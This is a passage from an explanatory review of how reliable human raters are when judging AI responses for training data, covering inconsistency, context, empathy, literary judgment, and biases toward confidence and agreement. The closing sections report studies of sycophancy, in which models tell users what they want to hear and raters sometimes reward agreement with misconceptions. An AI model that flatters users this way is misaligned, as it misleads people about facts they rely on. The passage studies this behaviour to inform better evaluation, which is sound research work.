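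Inconsistency isn't unusual elsewhere. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that people contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

### When inconsistency may be sensitivity to nuance

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100, without seeing any responses. Nobody rated exactly the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four.

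In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons of equivalent pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points, a stricter threshold than the 15 points used for PRISM. In 7.9% of the 392 comparisons of the other four pairs, the scores were in the wrong order by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, one person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The researchers doubt that inattention explains such results, because they had already excluded raters who failed attention checks and the rest scored clear-cut prompts sensibly.

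Seven pairs are too few to establish how often raters are inconsistent in general, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, which is open to question. One of the reactor prompts asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters scored the first about 15 points higher on average. In another pair, one prompt asked how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asked for detailed steps and left out that condition. A jump from 0 to 100 is hard to defend, but a rater whose two scores were closer may have noticed a nuance that the researcher considered irrelevant.

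The measure that Ghafouri and colleagues used to find inconsistent raters across the whole dataset has a similar problem. They calculated how much a person's scores varied across the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation expected from a random selection of the same person's scores. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

A rater who condemns every question about self-harm would do better on this measure than one who distinguishes a request for methods from a parent's question about what to lock away, because the second rater's scores on the theme would vary more. Removing "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove some of the people who pay most attention to context.

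Filtering out inconsistent raters could also make the remaining judgments stricter. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the other half. The paper's main text reports that this filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix, which describes a simulation with five raters per prompt, gives different numbers. Compared with using everyone, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did.

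If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 changes would be 11.3% of them. The two counts together would be 18.7%, so the figure in the main text may combine them, though the paper doesn't explain this. The simulation also didn't include a random half of the raters for comparison. Using a random half would probably change some verdicts too, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

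### The case for keeping disagreement

Many researchers think developers should record disagreement instead of removing it, an approach called perspectivism. Aroyo and Welty made an early case for it in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which questioned whether every item has a single true label. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) summarises their view that disagreement can reveal ambiguity in an item or differences in how people interpret it. It also cites Davani and colleagues (2022), who showed that majority voting can erase important differences between raters.

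Sometimes the raters in the minority know more about the context. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. If the academics outnumber the community members, a majority vote could discard the judgments of the people who best understand what the words mean.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) extends the argument to preference comparisons. Raters may weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy or tone differently, and the paper treats these differences as an expression of human values, not as errors. It notes, however, that they are hard to distinguish from errors in practice.

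Li and colleagues found some evidence that raters' disagreements are related to their backgrounds. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to rate them as less harmful. However, raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limited how much the traits could explain, but a developer still couldn't predict someone's rating well from their background.

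Forcing a choice between two reasonable responses can also penalise a sensible policy. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to underspecified prompts, those that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A model that asks which tablets someone takes, as its developer intended, could therefore score lower. A related problem is that standard reward models often favour one response as strongly when raters are split as when they nearly agree.

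### When the minority is right

The perspectivist argument is weaker for questions with a right answer. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh accuracy against brevity, but that doesn't make both answers about ibuprofen accurate. If three lay raters prefer the reassuring response and a pharmacist prefers the other, a majority vote discards the best-informed judgment. Recording that 75% preferred the reassuring response keeps the pharmacist's vote but treats it as a matter of taste.

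Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that experts can be outnumbered on complex tasks. They also warn that disagreement in existing datasets may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

A common statistical method for resolving disagreement can discount a rater who is right. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the correct answers and each rater's error rate together. Their method gives less weight to raters who often depart from the estimated answers, then updates those answers. This works well if most raters are usually right. If most of them share a blind spot, the method tends to treat a rater who notices what they miss as unreliable.

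A dissenting vote is more useful as a reason to check the item. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, each rater caught only 10% of the subtle flaws, so a majority of five missed nearly all of them. But at least one rater would notice the flaw in 41% of the items that had one. An infallible expert who settled every split vote would have to examine about 26% of all items, and would raise overall accuracy from 80% to 88%.

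More than two-thirds of those checks would be on ordinary items where a rater had made a careless mistake. The expert would also never see the other 59% of subtle flaws, because all five raters had missed them.

### Telling the cases apart

Asking raters for their reasons is one way to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote a one-sentence reason for every label, and in a second round they judged whether the reasons were valid. Labels whose reasons don't hold up are probably mistakes, and the rest are probably legitimate readings.

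Raters could also answer "I don't know". They did so 331 times and gave labels with reasons 1,933 times. Without the "I don't know" option, some of those 331 answers might have become arbitrary labels that looked like real disagreement.

In the ibuprofen example, a rater might explain their choice with a preference ("I prefer a direct answer") or a false claim ("the name of the tablet doesn't matter"). Other lay raters might well accept the false claim, so someone who knows the subject has to check it. People can also invent a plausible reason after choosing on instinct.

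Showing raters some items twice helps to identify choices they wouldn't make again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this gives only a rough estimate of consistency. With 20 repeats, a rater who is consistent 75% of the time in the long run could easily score between 55% and 95%. Repeats also don't reveal mistakes that a rater makes every time, such as always believing that ibuprofen is safe.

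If the prompt is underspecified, a developer can add the missing information, for example that the user takes ramipril and a diuretic, and ask the raters again. If they now agree, they had probably made different assumptions about the user. If the criterion is vague, the developer can replace "which is more helpful?" with separate questions about accuracy, tone and ease of use to see where the raters disagree.

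For questions of fact, the developer can show raters a reliable source, such as a drug reference that explains the kidney risk, and let them choose again. Raters who switch had probably missed the risk, while those who accept the evidence but keep their original choice have different priorities. Some raters may switch only because they take the source as a hint about the expected answer, so it would help to show sources that support neither response on other items. The developer should also check a random sample of unanimous votes for flaws that every rater missed.

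## Do raters notice whether a response fits its context and tone?

Raters may misjudge whether a response fits the person who asked because they have no information about that person. They may also know the situation and still misread it. Developers can often supply missing information, but raters who misread what they have need other help, such as training, more time or a clearer question.

### When raters don't know the context

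In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what changes when raters learn more about the user. They started with 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o labelled the queries by how much they left open, and could give a query several labels.

| Type of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76% |
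| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 19% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 2% |

The 76% overstates the problem, because an open-ended query can be a good one. A better guide is the 53% of queries (1,881) that three language models all classified as needing more context.

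The paper's main example is the question "Is coffee good for you?" In a pair of responses invented here for illustration, one explains clearly that coffee contains antioxidants and makes people more alert, while the other is clumsier but mentions that caffeine can raise blood pressure. A rater who sees only the question has no particular reason to care about blood pressure and may well choose the clearer response. A rater who then learns that the user has high blood pressure should prefer the clumsier one, because it contains what this user most needs to know. If the user is healthy and wants to know whether coffee will help them study, the clearer response is probably better.

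The researchers supplied this kind of context as follow-up questions with answers, as if the chatbot had asked the user before replying. For the coffee query, one question was "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer was "Yes". Language models generated these questions and answers, about nine per query. The 251 people who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic. So the context was mostly sensible, but raters also had to read a good deal that may not have mattered.

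Raters then compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters had the context. In the second, only the raters had it. In the third, both had it. Three raters judged each of 100 examples for each pair of models in each condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

Agreement among people typically rose by three to five percentage points when they had the context. The only statistically significant rise for people was almost nine points, when they compared responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B and the models had the context too. Agreement among AI judges rose by about three to eleven points.

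Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of the three raters who gave the most common answer. By this measure, three raters choosing by coin toss would score 75%, because at least two of them always match. They would score about 69% if each also called one pair in ten a tie. Raters without context scored between 66% and 71%, so they may have agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. The models in each pair ranked next to each other on a public leaderboard, which probably made many of the choices close.

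### Whether context changes which model wins

Context can also change which of two models wins. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, as judged by a majority of human raters. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | No context | Only raters had it | Models and raters had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 vs 49 | 41 vs 51 | 53 vs 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | 59 vs 38 | 46 vs 36 | 56 vs 24 |
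| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 vs 54 | 37 vs 50 | 49 vs 34 |

Human raters reversed two of the three rankings when they were told about the user and the models had written new responses using the same context. When the responses were written without that context, telling raters about the user didn't change the winner of any pair. The reversals may therefore have happened because GPT-4o and Gemma were better at adapting to a user, so they are weak evidence that raters notice context.

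The same information changed the AI judges' preferences more. GPT-4o's share of wins rose from 39% to 54% when the judges saw the context, even though the responses had been written without it, and the leader also changed in the other two model pairs. People may have missed differences that the AI judges caught. Or neither response may have mentioned blood pressure, so that a person reasonably saw no reason to prefer one while an AI judge gave too much weight to a trivial difference. The human percentages are based on only 80 to 93 pairs of responses each, so they could easily be off by ten points.

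Raters also wrote down their reasons, which GPT-4o sorted into those about surface features, such as clarity, length, formatting and tone, and those about content, such as relevance, correctness and completeness. Context reduced the share of surface reasons by five to seven percentage points. That looks like an improvement, but counting tone as a surface feature is debatable, since a gentle tone may matter more than an extra fact to a user who has just lost a parent.

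Unlike the other raters, those who had context had to mark whether each response satisfied every follow-up answer before choosing one, which meant about 18 marks for a typical pair. Completing this checklist may have made them agree more and write more about content. A study that gave some raters the context without the checklist could separate the effect of the checklist from that of the context.

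### What the person who asked can add

The person who asked a question knows its context, and often complains in the next message if the answer doesn't suit them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) examined whether these complaints contain information that a language model would otherwise miss.

In one study, researchers extracted complaints from real conversations and had two models each revise the criticised responses twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model then checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. Including the complaint raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the larger revising model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

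The researchers next took the cases in which only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. They asked an AI judge, which didn't see the complaint, to pick the better revision or declare a tie. The judge picked the fixed response in 34% of 215 cases for the larger model and 54% of 274 cases for the smaller one, with ties counted as failures.

A second experiment suggests why the judge did so badly. The researchers planted errors in good responses, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. When the judge compared the damaged response with the original, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did worse when it compared two revisions of the damaged response, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose the fixed version 55% of the time when the larger model wrote the revisions,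 and 81% when the smaller model did. The revisions also differed in many other ways, and the judge often seems to have favoured changes of style over the fix.

This is only indirect evidence that askers know something about their situation that a judge can't see. The researchers removed complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as one from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later explains that it should be vegan. Only 48% of the complaints passed this filter, so the study may have discarded much of the feedback that depended most on who was asking. The automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem also agreed poorly with a human annotator on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

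Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small number of human comparisons and found the task very difficult, because the responses were long, the important differences were small and the topics required knowledge of many fields. They didn't establish whether human raters would have done better than the AI judge.

### Judging empathy when the conversation is visible

Raters can disagree with experts about what a message conveys even when they have all the context they need. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations in which one participant described a personal problem and another tried to offer support. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots.

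The conversations came from four datasets, 50 from each. Each dataset has its own framework, which is a set of questions about the supporter's messages, and the four frameworks contain 21 questions in total. Some questions are about visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice, and others are about the effect on the person being supported, such as whether they would feel understood.

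Three of the paper's authors acted as the experts. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Between one and eleven lay raters judged each conversation, depending on the dataset, and the researchers averaged their scores. Three language models answered the same questions, and the main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table uses weighted kappa to show how closely lay raters and Gemini each agreed with the median of the three experts' scores on some of the questions.

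| What the raters judged | Experts with one another | Lay raters with experts | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
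| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour that is visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether a message showed understanding, which depends partly on what the supporter meant and how the other person took it. They also disagreed about how fluent a message was (kappa 0.28). When three specialists reach a kappa of only about 0.3, the question may be too vague to answer reliably.

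Lay raters agreed closely with the experts on whether a message expressed warmth, and reasonably well on whether it was relevant to the conversation (0.56). On both questions, their average scores were closer to the experts' median than the experts' scores typically were to one another.

Lay raters did much worse at recognising when a message dismissed someone's feelings. In one conversation about a problem at work, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's bad experience as something that happens to everybody. One lay rater agreed, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions, a third that it showed understanding, and a fourth that it encouraged the person to say more.

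Misreadings of this kind were common. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one lay rater thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is a little unfair to the lay raters, since a conversation could have as many as 11 of them, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual reading. Still, the reply sounds friendly, and a rater who assumes the supporter meant well could easily miss its effect.

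Neither a little training nor averaging several ratings closed the gap between lay raters and experts. The lay raters for one framework had up to an hour of training with feedback, but they still agreed with the experts less (0.51) than the experts agreed with one another (0.76) on whether a supporter explored someone's feelings. Kumar and colleagues note that the lay raters may have put in less effort, so the gap doesn't prove they lacked the ability.

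*Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than non-experts. The medians support this, but Gemini was nearly as poor as the non-experts at recognising dismissal, one of the failures that matter most to someone in distress.

The models also had more help than the lay raters. Their prompt included detailed guidance on empathic communication and three examples scored by the experts. The guidance included a criticism of a supporter who asks a lonely person, "Is there anyone else you can talk to about this?" In one of the paper's two main illustrations, the supporter asks almost the same question. A lay rater gave it the highest score for exploring the person's feelings, while the experts and the models rated it as weak. The lay raters might have done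 better with the same guidance.

### Are the experts right about empathy?

In one of the four datasets, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. Lay raters agreed with these ratings more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11 on the six questions that could be compared. The recipients' ratings are a natural standard if the purpose of a reply is to make someone feel heard.

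The result may partly reflect generous scoring. People who had received support mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and lay raters gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may have wanted to be polite, which would make their scores similar even if they had noticed different things. A reply can also make someone feel better without being good support, for example by agreeing that they should quit their job immediately.

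Lay raters' generous scoring probably also makes them look worse against experts than they are, since it lowers kappa even when both groups rank the messages in the same order. When a generous rater compares two responses, the generosity applies to both, so the choice between them may not change. A developer therefore can't infer from the low kappas how often lay raters would choose the less empathic of two responses.

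Some evidence indicates that people recognise empathy better than these scores suggest. In a later study, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that participants reliably recognised responses that met the standards of good empathic communication as more expressive of empathy. People often felt empathy without putting it into words, so someone who writes a clumsy reply may still recognise a good one. However, *Reading between the lines* (2026), which compared how well people and language models read emotions, found that text alone can contain enough information to judge someone's emotions accurately, and that people may not make full use of it.

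### Working out who "they" refers to

Some judgments of context, unlike judgments of empathy, have an agreed right answer. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and language models what "they" referred to in 174 Reddit comments. The word could refer to a group, to one specific person, or to nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Hartmann set the correct answers himself, and a colleague who labelled the comments independently largely agreed with him (kappa = 0.83).

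Some comments made sense only with the surrounding discussion, which raters could open through a link. In one, the writer complains that "them" posted on social media without replying to a personal email. Readers can't tell from that comment alone whether "them" means a person, a band or a company, but an earlier comment by the same writer makes clear that it means "an artist".

Each person judged 48 comments. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

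| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25 crowdworkers without a background in linguistics | 69.0% |
| 41 crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English | 68.5% |
| 7 university students chosen for their results in linguistics | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and self-described experts | 86.2% |
| Best language model (Kimi K3 with web search) | 94.5% |
| Best person | 95.7% |

The crowdworkers' claimed expertise made no difference, perhaps because the recruitment platform listed the skill as "English language", which many people with no training in linguistics would tick. The students did better than the crowdworkers even though English was their second language and the crowdworkers were native speakers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two of the seven students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. All the participants were women aged 20 to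 27, whom Hartmann expected to be especially good at the task, so a broader group might have scored lower.

Majority voting worked much better here than averaging did for empathy. The 48 voters were right about 70% of the time on average, but their majority was right 86% of the time. Many of their mistakes must have been on different comments, so lay raters can provide good judgments about context when most of them can find the answer.

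People were also good at the newest use of "they", which refers to one specific person. People did about as well on this use as on the plural, while the best model did significantly worse on it than on the plural. The model's overall lead came largely from cases where "they" refers to nobody in particular, which people found hardest.

Some of those errors came from the instructions. Hartmann had told raters to label words such as "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people chose the label meaning nobody in particular, which fits the general definition they had read. The models tended to follow the instruction as written. Accepting the people's answer on the three affected comments raises the accuracy of a selected group of the best raters only from 78.5% to 79.7%, but Hartmann also revised his categories as a result. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have blamed careless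 raters and missed the flaw in the instructions.

More context didn't always help the models. In one test on comments that depended on the discussion, GPT-5 did better without access to the discussion than with it. In a run where it had access, it was right on 84% of the comments for which it opened the discussion and 94% of the rest. The comments it looked up may have been harder, but long discussions also mention many people and groups that a model could mistake for the "they" in a comment.

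### Poetry and fiction

Literary judgment depends on tone, allusion and what a writer leaves unsaid. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked people who weren't poetry experts to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath. The 1,634 participants (a figure from the press release *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*) were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they tended to think ChatGPT's poems were the human ones.

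In a second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. According to Nature Asia, people who didn't know who wrote the poems preferred ChatGPT's. People who were told a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities than people who were told it was by a human, regardless of who actually wrote it.

ChatGPT's poems were simple and easy to follow. Porter and Machery think readers shared a mistaken rule and took the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. If they are right, the error was systematic.

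The text of the poems contained the information needed to tell them apart. In a reply to the study, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) noticed that ChatGPT wrote almost entirely in regular metre and four-line stanzas. He proposed a simple rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of both the human and the AI poems.

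Most participants had little experience with poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, and 67% were completely unfamiliar with the poet they had been assigned. Davis expects that readers would do very well if they first saw five examples of each kind. He may be right, since people can't easily spot patterns in a machine's writing before they know what to look for. But casual familiarity with poetry wasn't enough, since participants who reported more experience with it didn't do measurably better.

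Someone who fails to identify a poem's author may still be able to judge the poem. Davis considers the human poems far superior, and comes close to calling this an objective fact for Walt Whitman, but he accepts that someone might reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a difficult one. The study always kept the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 produced. That model is weak by current standards, and better ones may have fewer obvious habits to notice.

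Trained readers noticed more in a study of prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 people from leading American creative writing programmes with 516 general readers who had been to college. Both groups read pairs of short passages that imitated a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. A trained writer had written one passage and a language model the other. Without being told who wrote each passage, readers chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

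When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The study's odds ratios were 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for style, where numbers below 1 favour the human. These correspond to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time for quality and 29% for style. General readers leaned towards the AI passages on quality, choosing them about 57% of the time, and showed no clear preference on style.

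The trained readers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for the general readers. General readers would often have disagreed about the same pair, but as a group they still leaned towards the AI on quality. A developer who averaged enough of their judgments would get a stable result that trained readers would disagree with.

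Clichés explain part of the difference. The more strongly an automatic detector identified a passage as AI writing, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't mark such passages down. They may not have noticed the clichés, or they may not have minded them.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, which removed most of the clichés and other telltale habits. After that, trained readers also preferred the AI passages, choosing them 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, so their earlier verdict wasn't simply bias against machines. General readers chose the AI passages 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. The two groups had reached opposite verdicts on quality when the AI writing had noticeable flaws, but their verdicts were much closer once it had fewer.

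The trained readers are an imperfect standard for quality. They also wrote the human passages, although nobody judged their own, and creative writing programmes may teach a particular taste. Their judgments of style are more convincing because they can compare a passage with the author's own writing.

### Judging across languages and cultures

Raters often judge text in a language they learned later in life. The evidence is mixed on whether they miss nuances a native speaker would catch, but non-native speakers have done well on simple questions. In *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*, native and non-native speakers of English rated the acceptability of sentences written by people and by AI. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly, and both found the AI sentences slightly more acceptable. Hartmann's students also did at least as well as native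 speakers at working out what "they" meant.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the groups are equally good, especially with only seven students. Both tasks also concern the literal meaning or form of a sentence, so they don't test whether a rater can tell that a refusal is too blunt for a Japanese business letter or that a joke would offend at an Irish funeral. Fluency doesn't guarantee that kind of knowledge, and some native speakers lack it too.

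A response with no mistakes can also suit one culture better than another. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary responses would be to different kinds of users. The ratings were higher for users from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

Human raters judged the same responses for 75 queries, 25 on each kind of difference, and only partly agreed with these ratings. Their scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. Either the model or the people could be wrong, since neither belonged to all the groups whose needs they were asked to imagine. Developers would do better to ask people on low incomes whether a budgeting answer suits them, since those people are more likely to notice if it assumes a spare $500 a month.

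## Do confidence, length and flattery hide errors from raters?

Raters can see at a glance how long a response is, how sure it sounds and whether it agrees with the user. Checking one of its claims can take several minutes or require knowledge they don't have. In the ibuprofen example, anyone can tell within seconds that the first response sounds reassuring. A lay rater would have to consult a drug reference to find out what ibuprofen does to the kidneys, and work out which tablets the warning covers. Raters with 15 minutes to fact-check 500 words can't do that for every sentence, so they are tempted to go by the features they can judge quickly.

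Judging responses by their length and confidence does little harm if better responses are longer and more confident, but it produces systematic errors if wrong answers can look just as good.

### Which errors lower a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how much different errors affect a rater's overall opinion. They listed ten errors that a response to almost any request should avoid:

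- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring a required format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information given in the request
- self-contradiction

One group of crowdworkers marked whether each error was present in each of 900 texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Because the groups were separate, nobody scored a text for quality just after marking it as false.

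The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far each error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in less than 1% of the texts, so this finding means little.

Factual errors may have had a small effect because the people scoring quality didn't notice them, or noticed and didn't mind. The error labels may also have been unreliable, which would make factual errors look less important in a regression than they are. Raters agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

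As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different request. This mismatch doesn't make a response less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters were paying attention, since they scored the mismatched response below the other one more than 97% of the time. But they also marked mismatched responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often.

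Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of particular qualities. Raters may therefore not judge each error separately, even when each has its own box. In this case, a bad impression led raters to see errors that probably weren't there.

### How a confident tone changes what raters see

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a good impression can hide real errors. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. In other cases, they told the models to use very simple or very complex language. Raters judged 1,500 of the responses, and a third group confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

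The instructions might also have changed how many errors the responses contained, so the three researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves as a reference. They excluded refusals, because asking for caution had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, probably because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought the cautious responses had more errors.

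The researchers found fewer factual errors in responses written in complex language, but crowdworkers reported about the same number whatever the complexity. The crowdworkers also underestimated how repetitive complex and assertive responses were.

The reference labels are the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. They could also have missed errors. The models date from 2023, and their mistakes were probably easier to find than those of current models.

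Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but the researchers couldn't tell whether assertive responses seemed better or good responses seemed more assertive. They also suggest that RLHF makes models more assertive, but their evidence is mainly a comparison between two models that also differed in other ways.

### Raters' dislike of "I'm not sure"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same preference in four datasets used to train a reward model. They searched for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

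Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters showed no preference for strong certainty, which was also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% compared with 2.72%). The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. But the differences are small, and nobody checked whether the hedged responses were less accurate. Raters may well be right to prefer a correct answer to a response that says "I'm not sure".

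This need not conflict with the finding that assertive responses get higher scores, because a response can sound confident without claiming to be certain. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a chatbot's answer. People were willing to rely on the answer about 90% of the time if it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often if it began with a plain "The answer is". If it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So the first ibuprofen response can benefit from leaving out doubt without insisting that it is right.

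All the participants were from the United States, and people elsewhere may read hedges differently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the same over-reliance in languages other than English.

### Do raters prefer responses that agree with the user?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used these features to predict which response the rater had preferred.

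The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers, who couldn't use the internet, compared a response that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

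Flattery can't fully explain these mistakes, because the crowdworkers weren't the users whose beliefs the model was endorsing. They were more likely persuaded by a well-written argument they couldn't check. The researchers had also made the test difficult by using a reward model to select the best of 4,096 agreeable responses to each prompt.

People seem to enjoy it when a model agrees with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

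The main challenge to the idea that raters reward sycophancy comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), who point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is often correct. They had a language model sort users' claims in three datasets into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and score how far each response agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

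| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters modestly preferred agreement, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which suggests they had some ability to tell when agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

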